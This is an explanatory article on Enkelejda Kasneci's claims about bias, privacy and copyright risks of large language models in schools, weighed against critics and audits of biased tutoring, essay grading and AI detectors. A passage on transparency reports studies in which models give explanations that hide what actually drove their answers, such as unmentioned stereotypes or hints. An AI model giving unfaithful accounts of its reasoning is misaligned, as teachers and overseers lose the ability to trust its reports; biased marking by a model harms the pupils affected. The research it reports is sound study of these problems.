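# Enkelejda Kasneci on bias, fairness and privacy risks of large language models in education

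## What Kasneci argues, and what her critics dispute

Enkelejda Kasneci is a computer scientist and professor of Human-Centered Technologies for Learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she also directs the Center for Educational Technologies. Her research combines artificial intelligence with virtual reality and eye tracking to build tools for learners, according to TUM's profile *Prof. Dr. Enkelejda Kasneci*. In early 2023 she coordinated *ChatGPT for good?* by Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues, a paper in which 23 researchers argue that large language models can help learners and that the risks, including bias, loss of privacy and copyright infringement, are manageable. Critics argue that the models absorb social inequality from their training text, and that most of the proposed remedies come too late to remove it.

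### How a language model learns

A large language model is a program trained to predict what comes next in a text. Developers gather a very large body of writing, the training data, and split it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The program takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, to make the token that actually follows more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, so it can write an essay or answer a question. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Developers can later fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as answers from a chemistry course.

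This procedure does not separate rules of language from social habits. If writers specify "woman doctor" but rarely "man doctor", the model learns that a doctor without further description is a man. BERT, an early language model from Google, linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words than it did other phrases. A model is biased in this sense if its output for or about different groups of people differs systematically in ways that their work or needs do not justify. A model that comments on essays or proposes exercises draws on the same associations. Only a test can show whether an association from web text ever changes the mark on a real essay.

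### The 2023 paper

*ChatGPT for Good?* first appeared as a preprint at the end of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's public launch. The preprint is labelled a position paper, and the revised version, published in *Learning and Individual Differences* in April, is labelled a commentary. Neither includes new experiments. The journal credits Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci, then at the University of Tübingen, with the original draft, and the other 21 authors with reviewing and editing. The argument is therefore the group's, and her interviews are the better guide to her own views.

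After surveying what the models could do for learners and teachers, Kasneci and her co-authors set out twelve challenges and suggest remedies for each. Copyright comes first, bias second and privacy eighth. Most of the others concern teaching: pupils may let the model think for them, teachers may rely on it too much, nobody may be able to tell who wrote an essay, and false answers may sound convincing. The list also includes cost and energy use. After the twelve, they raise two more issues, interfaces that suit the user's age and fair access for people who lack money or do not speak English.

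Kasneci and colleagues write that language models can "perpetuate and amplify existing biases" and so treat some groups unfairly. For example, local knowledge about small ethnic groups can become less prominent. On privacy, they warn that student data is often sensitive and that people may steal it, access it without authorization or use it for purposes other than education. On copyright, they point out that a model may reproduce a full sentence or even a paragraph from its training data, an effect known as memorization.

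None of these three passages cites an empirical study, though the authors discuss such studies in some detail elsewhere. They describe, for instance, an experiment in which trainee teachers who received adaptive feedback justified their diagnoses of pupils' learning difficulties better than trainees who received static feedback. Most of the evidence in the paper therefore supports its claims about benefits. That does not make the warnings wrong, and the authors list bias and copyright among the matters that still need research. But their view that these three risks are "manageable" is expert opinion rather than an empirical finding.

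Soon after New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT, Kasneci called the ban the wrong approach and "the easy way out" in *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education*, an interview that the German science news service idw distributed as a press release in February 2023. She argued that the tools exist and will improve, so schools have to learn to use them constructively. The alarm reminded her of the early debates about Wikipedia, when people feared that pupils would copy most of their homework from the internet. She added that if a program can write the answers to an exam, that also reflects on the exam.

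Kasneci expects the people whom schools now serve badly to gain the most from large language models. Anyone with internet access could learn from such a tool, however poor the schools in their country. A person whose disability makes writing difficult could express themselves better and take a fuller part in society. A pupil preparing for an exam at home could use one to work on their weak points, which she thinks a classroom can hardly offer. Her own group had just built a tool that comments on an essay's verb tenses, with advice that could be matched to the child's age and skill. In a short essay, *Generative AI for all?*, she ascribes an "unbounded potential" to such technologies, partly because they are cheap and adapt to the learner. For the many pupils who have no tutor, even a flawed one may be an improvement.

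The paper makes this claim less confidently than the interview does. The twelfth challenge it lists is that language models cannot adapt to students' diverse needs and may not provide the personalization that effective learning requires. The authors expect more advanced models to do better, but in early 2023 the main benefit promised to disadvantaged learners was still a prediction.

Kasneci and colleagues also argue that biased output is not unique to education, and that a teacher who handles it sensibly can use it to introduce pupils early to bias in society. A class might ask a model for stories about a nurse and an engineer, then discuss what kind of person it describes in each. This works for output that pupils can see and compare, but it does little for a pupil who gets a lower mark than a classmate for equally good work, because neither the pupil nor the teacher is likely to compare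 the two essays.

Kasneci and her co-authors believe the risks are manageable "despite many difficulties and challenges", and they offer their remedies as a starting point. Their claim depends on developers, schools and governments doing a good deal of work. They regard human oversight, meaning review by a person who can correct or reject what the model produces, as indispensable. They also warn that without fair access the technology may widen the education gap "like no other technology before it". However, they set no level of bias or data loss at which a school ought to stop using a model, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against their conclusion.

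### What changed by 2026

In 2023 Kasneci advised all teachers to try out the tools with their students. *Between Hype and Reality* (2026), the TUM Center for Educational Technologies' summary of an interview she gave to the German education magazine *didacta*, shows a change in emphasis. She now wants schools to move beyond unstructured use of public chatbots and adopt systems built to the standards of teaching and the psychology of learning. Otherwise, she argues, learners may lose skills, skip steps or hand over their thinking before they understand the subject. She says a pupil should first learn to write an essay and only then ask a program for feedback.

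Two TUM projects illustrate what she has in mind. PEER is a free web application that guides pupils through improving an essay, and SARAkids is a reading assistant that tracks a child's eye movements and helps in real time. A record of where a child looks is unusually intimate data, and Kasneci has researched how to protect eye-tracking data.

The more important change concerns inequality. In 2023 the group worried that cost and language would limit who had access to the technology. In 2026 Kasneci describes a new digital divide in how learners use it. Students with solid prior knowledge and a supportive environment tend to use AI productively, while those who lack the basics are more tempted to let it do the task. This is a considerable concession, because the 2023 interview expected many of the learners in the second group to benefit, and equal access would not close this gap. She recommends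 systematic AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what the tools do and where they fail, ideally by secondary school at the latest, along with continuous training for teachers.

Much of Kasneci's position is unchanged. Over-reliance was already among the twelve challenges, and she still sees AI as a partner in learning and considers education a human task. The center's summary does not mention bias from training data, privacy or copyright, so it provides no evidence that her judgment of those risks has changed.

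### The critics' case

Bender, Gebru and colleagues had made the case against this position before the paper appeared. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they argued that very large collections of web text favor the views of people who already dominate society. Kasneci and her co-authors do not cite them. Bender and colleagues traced how text is selected, beginning with who writes online. Developers built the training data of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Harassment makes the large platforms less welcoming to some groups, and web crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where those groups talk.

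Cleaning the data narrows it again. GPT-3's developers filtered for pages resembling GPT-2's data, Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the skew of the older data shaped the new data. The filter for another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, including pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another.

If each step favors the same voices, adding more text does not correct the imbalance. Bender and colleagues also put little trust in checks on the finished model, because a tester has to know in advance which groups to compare, and automatic measures of offensive language can rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it names a marginalized group. They want developers to choose and document their data from the start, and to collect no more than they can document.

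Part of this evidence is dated because it comes from BERT, GPT-3 and other models of that period. Developers have since added a stage of training that uses people's ratings to make particularly offensive answers less likely. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, acknowledges this in her essay for UNESCO's 2025 collection *AI and the future of education*, but adds that the same stage produces systems that tend to give users what they want to see. The 2021 paper is best known for the term "stochastic parrot", which describes a language model as stringing words together without reference to meaning. The argument about bias does not depend on that description, because a far more capable model can still absorb a skewed picture of society from skewed text.

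Others have applied the argument to education. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, an April 2026 conference paper that builds on Bender and colleagues, says that generative AI reproduces the patterns of its training data "by design". It reports that two of eight models gave lower marks to the same mathematics when the examples hinted at a poorer home. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) traces the problem further back, to designers who picture a "universal user": young, able-bodied, Western, fluent in a dominant language and with easy access to technology. Students with disabilities, who are among the people for whom Kasneci has the most hope, do not fit that picture.

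Rebecca Eynon, who studies education and technology at Oxford, gives the most precise version of the objection that the remedies treat symptoms. Her paper *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* discusses historical bias, in which a model reflects existing inequality even when its sample is accurate and valid. For example, career guidance software trained on current employment data might not suggest science or engineering to girls, because few women now work in those fields. A more representative sample would not fix this, since the data already describe the world correctly. Eynon argues that data scientists tend to reduce the bias of a particular system while accepting the status quo, and that their numerical corrections largely ignore questions of justice and power.

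How far the objection applies depends on how a school uses the model. Many of Eynon's examples are systems that predict grades or recommend a path through education, and a chatbot that explains fractions does neither. Kasneci and colleagues' first remedy for bias is diverse data for training or fine-tuning, so they propose more than patching finished models. But schools usually buy models rather than train them, so most of what they can do is check for bias after the model is built.

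Sparrow and Flenady, two philosophers at Monash University, doubt that teachers will check the software's work. In *Bullshit universities* (2025), they cite the 2023 paper as an example of the promise that AI will supplement teachers rather than replace them, and they call that promise naive given how automation has gone elsewhere. They point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right. Watching a mostly reliable system is often more demanding than doing the work oneself, so they expect that teachers whose software generally marks well will soon stop reading the essays, while remaining responsible for the errors.

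The objection matters because the benefits depend on saving time. Kasneci and her co-authors report a system that cut grading effort in large courses by up to 85 percent, and a teacher who saves that much effort puts far less into each answer. But Sparrow and Flenady base their forecast about teachers on automation in other settings, and studies of teachers could confirm or refute it.

Bender disputes the starting point. In the UNESCO volume she argues that nobody has to accept AI in education as inevitable, that companies profit from student data even when the product is free, and that the default answer to a vendor can be "No, thank you". After a UNESCO conference in September 2025 she criticized the phrase "human-centered", which also appears in the name of Kasneci's professorship, though Bender was not speaking of her. She wrote that if refusal is not an option, then "we have in fact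 centered the technology, not the people", in a post reprinted in her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (*Back to School is Better Without "AI"*, 2025).

Kasneci's "There is no going back" and Bender's refusal partly address different questions. A school cannot stop its pupils from using chatbots at home, and by 2026 Kasneci had observed them doing so for homework and research. But the school can decide whether to buy such a system and whether to let it mark pupils' work.

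That decision depends on three disputed points. The first is whether language models disadvantage some learners, through the marks and feedback they produce or through who benefits from them. The second is whether monitoring, transparency and human oversight can control bias once a model is in use. The third is whether a student's consent protects the personal data that personalization relies on, and whether asking authors for permission can protect work that, in Bender's view, developers have already stolen.

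## How language models can disadvantage some learners

Kasneci and colleagues give one example of bias, the fading of local knowledge about small ethnic groups, which concerns what a model leaves out. The main tests since then measure whether a model treats two learners differently because of who they are. Their results are relevant to the general warning that models perpetuate and amplify bias, but they neither confirm nor refute the example. They also provide more evidence about whether models perpetuate bias than about whether they amplify it, because showing amplification would require comparing models with the teachers and textbooks that pupils already have.

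Learners can lose out because of the content a model produces, the marks it gives, or unequal access to a tool that others use well. The evidence for these three problems varies considerably in quality.

### Biased content

Researchers test content with a bias audit. They choose a task, such as explaining one algebra problem, and request it repeatedly, changing only the student profile in the request. The profiles differ in one detail or a known combination of details. The researchers convert each answer into a number, such as the school grade a reader would need to follow it, and use a statistical test to check whether the numbers differ between groups by more than chance would produce. Because only the profile changed, a consistent difference must come from the model's response to it.

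Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, ran an early audit of this kind on nine models. They described each student by a single characteristic, such as a disability, religion or income level. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of varying difficulty. In the other, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated its American school grade level with three formulas based on word and sentence length.

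Their main score, Mean Absolute Bias, compares related groups. It is calculated by taking each group's average difficulty, subtracting the average across all the related groups, and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the groups are. The score is the mean of these results with the minus signs removed, so zero means equal treatment. Because of the division, the score doesn't reflect the size of the gap between groups. If a model writes for low-, middle- and high-income students at grades 10, 10.5 and 11, the score is about 0.82. It is the same for grades 8, 10.5 and 13, though the gap is five times as wide.

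The score was highest for income and lowest for sex and race. The direction of the bias was less consistent. GPT-4o chose easier texts for female students than for male ones, and harder texts for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote the explanations itself, both patterns reversed. Weissburg and colleagues consider bias in either direction harmful, because a text can be too hard or too easy for a student.

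Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, examined the combined effect of several student characteristics. Their Indian student profiles combined caste, income, gender, disability, location, type of college, school board and language of schooling. Their American profiles replaced caste with race and left out language of schooling. They drew 100 profiles from about 5,000 possible combinations in each country and presented them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B. The problems used in the study came from mathematics competitions and the entrance examination for the IITs, India's elite engineering colleges. No profile included information about the student's ability.

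Income affected the grade level of explanations in all four models. On the entrance examination problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.30 for high-income Americans and 10.65 for low-income Americans. They averaged 11.57 for students without a disability and 10.70 for disabled students. Schooling in Hindi or another regional language lowered the level in three of the models, although every request was in English. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalized combinations of traits was up to 2.55 grade levels. Even among profiles of students at the elite IITs, explanations for disabled students were 0.68 grade levels simpler than those for students without a disability.

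In the same audit, caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions after correction for the large number of comparisons. GPT-OSS 20B wrote slightly more complex explanations for disabled students. Differences along a single characteristic were mostly below one grade level, so the figure of 2.55 describes the two ends of the range, not the typical student.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Part of their evidence is that the explanations varied more in level as profiles gained characteristics, but separate effects that simply add up would produce that too. Better evidence is that the penalty for disability depended on caste. It was 1.06 grade levels for Scheduled Tribes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes, both of which the Indian constitution recognizes as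 disadvantaged groups. The penalty for Scheduled Castes was smaller than for the General category. The characteristics therefore do seem to interact, but belonging to a disadvantaged caste group did not always increase the penalty for disability, as "compounding" suggests it would.

In one example, Qwen explained the same circuit problem to a wealthy IIT student from a big city and to a poor, disabled student from a rural area at a state college. The first explanation scored at grade 18.66 for readability and went almost straight to the calculation. The second scored at grade 8.42, began by defining a lamp and a capacitor, and reached the length limit before the later steps. Both wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 and conclude that the capacitor has 100 volts across it. The correct figure is about 173 volts, because these voltages peak at different moments in an alternating-current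 circuit and cannot simply be subtracted. The error would mislead both students, and a readability formula cannot detect it.

The simpler text might even be better for some readers, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that any level is best. They object to the model choosing the level from the student's background, not to personalization in general. Kasneci and her co-authors had proposed adapting output to a student's prior knowledge and performance, which is close to what Gupta and colleagues want. They would also let students choose among explanations of different complexity.

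Other audits found smaller or less consistent effects. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, gave eight models the choosing task designed by Weissburg and colleagues, this time varying gender and ethnicity. GPT-4.1's Mean Absolute Bias for gender was 0.00 when the prompt cast it as the student and 0.57 when it was cast as the teacher. A school that tested it for gender bias in only one role would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.60 as the student and 0.05 as the teacher. For ethnicity, every model showed some bias in both roles, with scores between 0.47 and 0.90, though these scores do not measure how far apart the chosen texts were in difficulty.

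The school also could not infer much from a model's general reputation. Mekky and colleagues tested the same models on medical, legal, hiring and other tasks, and found that fairness in one field did not predict fairness in another. For example, o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, was among the fairest on medical questions but the second least fair in education.

All these audits look at a single answer, whereas a tutor holds a conversation. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a test published in September, paired five tutoring models with one simulated student, a small language model instructed to make plausible mistakes and show little motivation. Only the tutor was told the student's supposed gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Another model judged each of the tutor's turns on whether it spotted the mistake, withheld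 the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone. This judge agreed well with three human annotators on a sample of 180 turns.

For each question, the researchers compared the conversations of two groups and calculated a value between −1 and 1, where zero means that neither group came out ahead overall. They treat a distance of 0.10 from zero as meaningful. First language and immigration produced the largest differences, up to 0.28 in physics for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gender and income mattered less. Income stood out in the two earlier audits, perhaps because reading level and tutoring behavior are different things.

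These figures are averages of absolute values, so they show that a tutor treated two groups differently, but not which group it helped more. Because positive and negative differences can't cancel out, chance alone keeps the average above zero, and results just over 0.10 are weaker evidence than the largest ones.

Zhao and colleagues report two findings that bear on Kasneci's hope that systems built for teaching will do better than general chatbots. First, the most consistent tutor was the least capable one, Llama 3.1 8B, although it too showed clear differences in physics when it received only a student's name. Second, extra training in how to teach did not make Qwen fairer overall. Compared with the ordinary Qwen, the trained version's tone in physics varied less between groups, but its ability to spot mistakes varied more, and the gap linked to first language was larger in all three subjects.

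Written feedback can also vary with the gendered words in an essay. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) took 600 real student essays, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and asked six models for comments. In every model, the comments changed more when male words became female than when female words became male. Comments on essays with male cues tended to leave decisions to the writer, while comments on those with female cues tended to be more controlling. However, the swapped words often refer to people in the essay rather than its author, so the results are better evidence of how models respond to gendered language than of how they respond to girls.

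Synthetic profiles can isolate a cause because they can be made to differ in only one respect, as two real pupils never do, and testing with them exposes nobody to worse teaching. They cannot show how often the problem occurs. Few pupils would tell a chatbot their caste or their parents' income, though a school system that draws on student records might supply such facts, and a model may infer others from a name or writing style. Real pupils also reveal what they know as they work, and a tutor with that information might rely less on labels such as caste or income. Pupils can also ask for a harder explanation or stop reading. Zhao and colleagues note that simulated students differ from real ones in their errors, their persistence and how they seek help. The audits show that models can treat equal learners unequally, which justifies a warning, but none of the audits discussed here measured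 whether anyone learned less.

### Biased grading

Unequal marks are easier to recognize as harm, because equally good essays should receive the same mark whoever wrote them. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 5,592 essays from a collection of more than 25,000 by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Non-native speakers of English had written 561 of the essays tested. Trained raters had already given each essay a mark from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, GPT-4o marked each essay and inferred from the text alone whether its writer was a native speaker.

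When GPT-4o correctly inferred a writer's background, its marks were about 0.21 points further from the human marks for non-native writers than for native ones. This gap between the two groups nearly disappeared when the model inferred the background wrongly or was uncertain. Gender made little difference to the marks.

The study leaves open whether GPT-4o recognizes non-native writers and then marks them unfairly. The model inferred language background correctly for about 82 percent of the essays on which it gave an answer, while a program that always answered "native" would have been right for 90 percent of all the essays. The non-native writers it identified were probably those whose English differed most from the norm, and their essays may be harder to mark. The pattern also varied by topic. Even among correctly identified writers, the model's marking errors were larger for native speakers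 on at least two of the six topics. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the marks of non-native writers were too high or too low, and they cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's scores showed no significant bias by first language. They also measure accuracy against human raters' marks, so if the raters marked some pupils unfairly, a model that copied them would appear accurate.

A smaller experiment found that language models marked essays down for non-native or informal phrasing. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each one in three ways, with grammar errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing, without changing the content. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to ignore style when grading. On a ten-point scale,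 Llama still took an average of 1.35 points off the essays with non-native phrasing and 1.90 off the informal ones, while Qwen took off 0.90 and 1.20.

The models deducted little in mathematics and programming, as one might expect where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Bias can still affect mathematics marks, as with the two models that marked the same solutions lower when the examples hinted at a poorer home. There were only 20 essay questions, and the researchers' imitation of non-native English may be cruder than real non-native writing. It is also hard to rewrite an argument in slang without weakening it a little. Still, the result is consistent with the concern about non-native writers, and it suggests that a teacher cannot remove the bias just by telling the model to be fair.

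Software that looks for cheating can also disadvantage people who write in a second language, by flagging their honest work as machine-written. Kasneci and her co-authors expected detectors such as GPTZero to help teachers recognize machine-written text, but they considered better assignments the real long-term solution. GPTZero relies on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases, which makes their work predictable too.

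Later in 2023, Liang and colleagues published *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of these essays to AI, while they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. A pupil whose essay is misclassified could face an accusation of cheating as well as a lower mark.

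Later work found that the bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues at the testing company ETS built their own detectors from essays written for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), they reported almost perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. A school that buys a general detector has no good reason to assume that this result applies to its own pupils, because it lacks a testing company's thousands of essays on the same questions from known writers.

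### Unequal access

The 2023 paper treats access mainly as a matter of language and money. Most research on language models concerns English, so Kasneci and colleagues expect learning with them to be easier and more efficient for English speakers. They cite BLOOM, an open model designed for 46 languages, as a sign of progress, but see much room for improvement. But in the audits' Indian profiles, the language of a student's earlier schooling changed the explanation even when the conversation was in English, so a pupil who knows enough English to use the tool may still get less from it.

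The authors worry more about schools' budgets than pupils'. Maintaining a model can be a financial burden for a poor school, so they suggest open models that others have already trained, shared computing services, partnerships and smaller versions that need less power. They also want governments to help ensure equal access. Mekky and colleagues found that open models were less fair on average than commercial ones when all the fields they tested were taken together, but fairer in education. On a scale where 1 is best, the four open models averaged about 0.55 in education and the four commercial ones 0.44. The open models ranged from 0.20 to 0.87, though, and a fair model may still teach poorly. Poor schools need not accept more bias to save money, but they would have to choose carefully, which takes expertise.

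Kasneci worried in 2026 that less prepared students are the ones who let AI do their work. That problem would be harder to solve with subsidies. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) reviewed 70 empirical studies in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* and found that recurring risks included over-reliance and weaker independent learning. The review supports her account of what can go wrong, but not her claim about which students it happens to.

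A trial in Sierra Leone comes closer to testing that claim. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. This supports both Kasneci's early optimism, because the tool helped pupils in a poor country, and her later concern, because the stronger students gained most.

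Weaker students may have benefited less because they struggled with the reading or had gaps in their knowledge that eight weeks could not close. The trial does not show that they relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves. Teachers led the lessons, so the uneven benefit cannot be explained by students using a chatbot without a teacher. A school that looks only at its average score could record a success even as the difference between its stronger and weaker students grows.

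## Whether monitoring, transparency and human oversight can keep bias in check

Kasneci and colleagues propose six remedies for bias. One is to compare groups of students regularly, which would expose a widening gap between them. They give each remedy a single bullet point and do not say who should carry it out, but that largely depends on who controls the model.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Who could do it |
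|---|---|---|
| Diverse data for training or fine-tuning | The model does not learn one group's writing as the norm | The developer, or a ministry or university that fine-tunes an open model |
| Regular monitoring across groups | Gaps between groups come to light early | The developer, a school authority or outside researchers |
| Fairness measures and bias correction | A number reveals a gap and a correction narrows it | Mostly the developer |
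| Transparency | Users understand the output and the data and assumptions behind it | The developer |
| Training for educators | Teachers recognize bias and other failures | Ministries, universities and schools |
| Continual updates with expert review | New data replaces skewed data, and experts catch what remains | The developer for updates, teachers for review |

A school that buys a commercial chatbot has no control over new data or updates, but it can do some bias correction itself. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to essays from a small group. Post-processing changes the results afterwards, for instance by lowering the pass mark for a group that the model marks too harshly. A school could make that adjustment in a spreadsheet, but it would need to record which group each pupil belongs to and explain to parents why two pupils with the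 same score got different results.

Monitoring is hard for a single school because it has few essays to compare. Suppose a model takes half a point, on a six-point scale, off every essay by a second-language writer. In a class of 25 with three such writers, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups' averages by about half a point, assuming an ordinary spread of marks. A tester would need nearly 50 essays from each group to detect the gap reliably, and even then it might reflect a real difference in quality. A bias audit avoids that problem by submitting the same essay under different student profiles. A school authority could do this through the ordinary chat window, but it would have to repeat the audit whenever the developer changed the model.

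Transparency has a different weakness because a model may explain its own answers incorrectly. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that models gave stereotyped answers to questions designed to reveal social bias, and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions given to newer models that reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. A teacher who asks a model why an essay got a 3 will probably receive a sensible explanation whether or not the mark was fair.

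### Choosing a measure of fairness

The call for fairness measures does not specify which one to use, and a grader can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In an invented example, 60 of 100 students in group A and 30 of 100 in group B meet a standard. An automatic grader passes 90 percent of the students who meet it and 10 percent of those who do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
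| Students who meet the standard | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, passed | 54 | 27 |
| Students who do not meet it | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, passed | 4 | 7 |
| Total passes | 58 | 34 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 93% | 79% |

The grader is fair when judged by its error rates, because a student's group doesn't change the chance of passing, either for those who meet the standard or for those who fall short. But it passes 58 percent of group A and 34 percent of group B, so it favors group A when judged by pass rates. A pass is also less reliable in group B, where about one in five is a mistake, and an employer who knew this would have a reason to trust those students' certificates less.

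Fixing one measure makes another worse. To reach 58 passes in group B, the grader would have to pass at least 28 students who do not meet the standard. To make passes equally likely to be correct in both groups, it could wrongly pass only 2 of group B's 70 weaker students instead of 7, so that 27 of 29 passes were correct. But then the error rates would no longer match, because a weaker student would have a 10 percent chance of passing in group A and a 3 percent chance in group B.

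Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about predicting which offenders will reoffend. Let p be the share of a group that meets the standard, c the share of its passes that are correct, and m the share of its qualified students whom the grader fails. The share of unqualified students who pass is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m).

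For group A this is 1.5 × 0.074 × 0.9, or 10 percent. If two groups differ in p but have the same c and m, the result must also differ, unless every pass is correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless prediction is perfect. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most for a given use, and Kasneci and her co-authors do not discuss who should.

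For a final examination, equal error rates seem the most defensible choice because they protect a student who has done the work. But checking them requires knowing who truly meets the standard, and in practice that knowledge usually comes from teachers' marks. None of the three measures explains why only 30 students in group B meet the standard, a question Eynon thinks data scientists tend to skip.

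Fairness is also harder to judge in teaching, because teaching is meant to change what students can do. René Kizilcec and Hansol Lee, in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, distinguish a tool that helps every group equally from one that narrows the gap between groups. If fairness means narrowing the gap, a fair tutor gives more help to students who are behind, and a rule that every group must receive the same output would forbid this. It would also forbid much of the personalization that Kasneci and colleagues recommend. A better test is whether two learners from different groups who know the same things get equally useful help.

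### How well the models grade

Kasneci's group has tested language models as graders. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with 37 German teachers. Kasneci co-authored the study, which appeared at a conference in March 2025. The teachers and models rated 20 stories by pupils in years 7 and 8 on ten criteria, including plot logic, spelling and an overall judgment, each on a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 being best. Three to seven teachers rated each story, and their average served as the benchmark. Each model rated each story ten times, and these ratings were also averaged.

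OpenAI's o1 came closest to ranking the stories as the teachers did. Its overall scores correlated with theirs at .74, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, compared with .58 for GPT-4 and .42 for GPT-3.5. But each newer version also gave higher scores on average. The teachers' average was 3.65, compared with 3.85 for GPT-3.5, 4.34 for GPT-4 and 4.41 for o1.

o1 scored generously on everything except spelling and punctuation, where its average was 2.91 and the teachers' was 3.43. With only 20 stories, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it would most disadvantage pupils who spell badly, including many second-language learners and pupils with dyslexia.

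Seßler and colleagues also correlated the overall score with the score for each criterion to see what drove it. The teachers gave heavy weight to the main part of the story, while GPT-4 gave more weight to spelling and vivid language. This method provides sounder transparency than asking the model to explain its scores, because it relies on how the model scored 20 stories. GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria nearly always correlated at .8 or more, perhaps because a model generates each score with the previous ones in its context. A teacher who sees ten scores may take them for ten independent judgments when most of them follow the first.

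When the two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, rated the same story repeatedly, their ratings barely agreed from one run to the next. Llama's average of 3.55 was nonetheless the closest to the teachers', so a school that compared only averages would have picked one of the worst graders. Kasneci and her co-authors had suggested open models to schools with little money, but in 2024 schools that followed this suggestion would have got much less reliable ratings.

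All five models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Two later studies suggest which weaknesses may last longer. In *Towards Adaptive Feedback with AI* (2025), by Seßler, Kasneci and two colleagues, experts who did not know the source of each comment judged a model's feedback on students' experiment reports to be as good overall as teachers' feedback, but weaker at identifying and explaining students' specific errors. The newer open models that Jadhav and colleagues tested still penalized informal and non-native phrasing, which is consistent with GPT-4's sensitivity to surface language.

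Even perfect agreement with teachers would not rule out bias. If a grader copied the teachers' average on every essay but unfairly took half a point off the one in ten written by second-language writers, its scores would still correlate with the teachers' at more than .98, given the spread of marks in this study. Agreement also would not reveal unfair marking by the teachers themselves, a limitation that the study by Yang and colleagues shares. Seßler and colleagues did not compare groups of pupils, and 20 stories would have been too few for that.

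### Whether teachers check the results

The most direct evidence on Sparrow and Flenady's prediction that teachers will stop checking comes from a German survey. *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026), an October press release from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, reports in its headline that 7 percent of teachers have already used AI to give grades without checking them. *Lehrer vergeben ungeprüft Noten durch KI*, pressetext's news report on the survey, adds that one in five teachers has used AI to check assignments and exams.

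Most teachers do not use AI for marking at all, which makes seven percent more significant than it sounds. If both figures refer to all teachers, as the wording suggests, roughly a third of those who have used AI to check work have at some point let a grade through unread. This supports Sparrow and Flenady more than the headline figure does. It does not show how often these teachers do so, or whether the grades were for vocabulary tests or final exams. Teachers may also be reluctant to admit it, and nobody knows how carefully the others read.

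Schools are unevenly equipped for good oversight. According to the same press release, 57 percent of teachers have clear rules on AI at their school, and half feel overwhelmed by AI. The pollster forsa's *KI-Regelwerke für die Schule*, a survey of 1,054 teachers from the winter of 2025–26, also found limited awareness of rule sets for AI. Bitkom's *Schule und KI* (2026), a telephone survey of 501 secondary teachers, found that 58 percent feel unsure when using AI. A quarter use a private account for school purposes, sometimes alongside one from the school. A head teacher monitoring grading for bias cannot see what happens in those private accounts.

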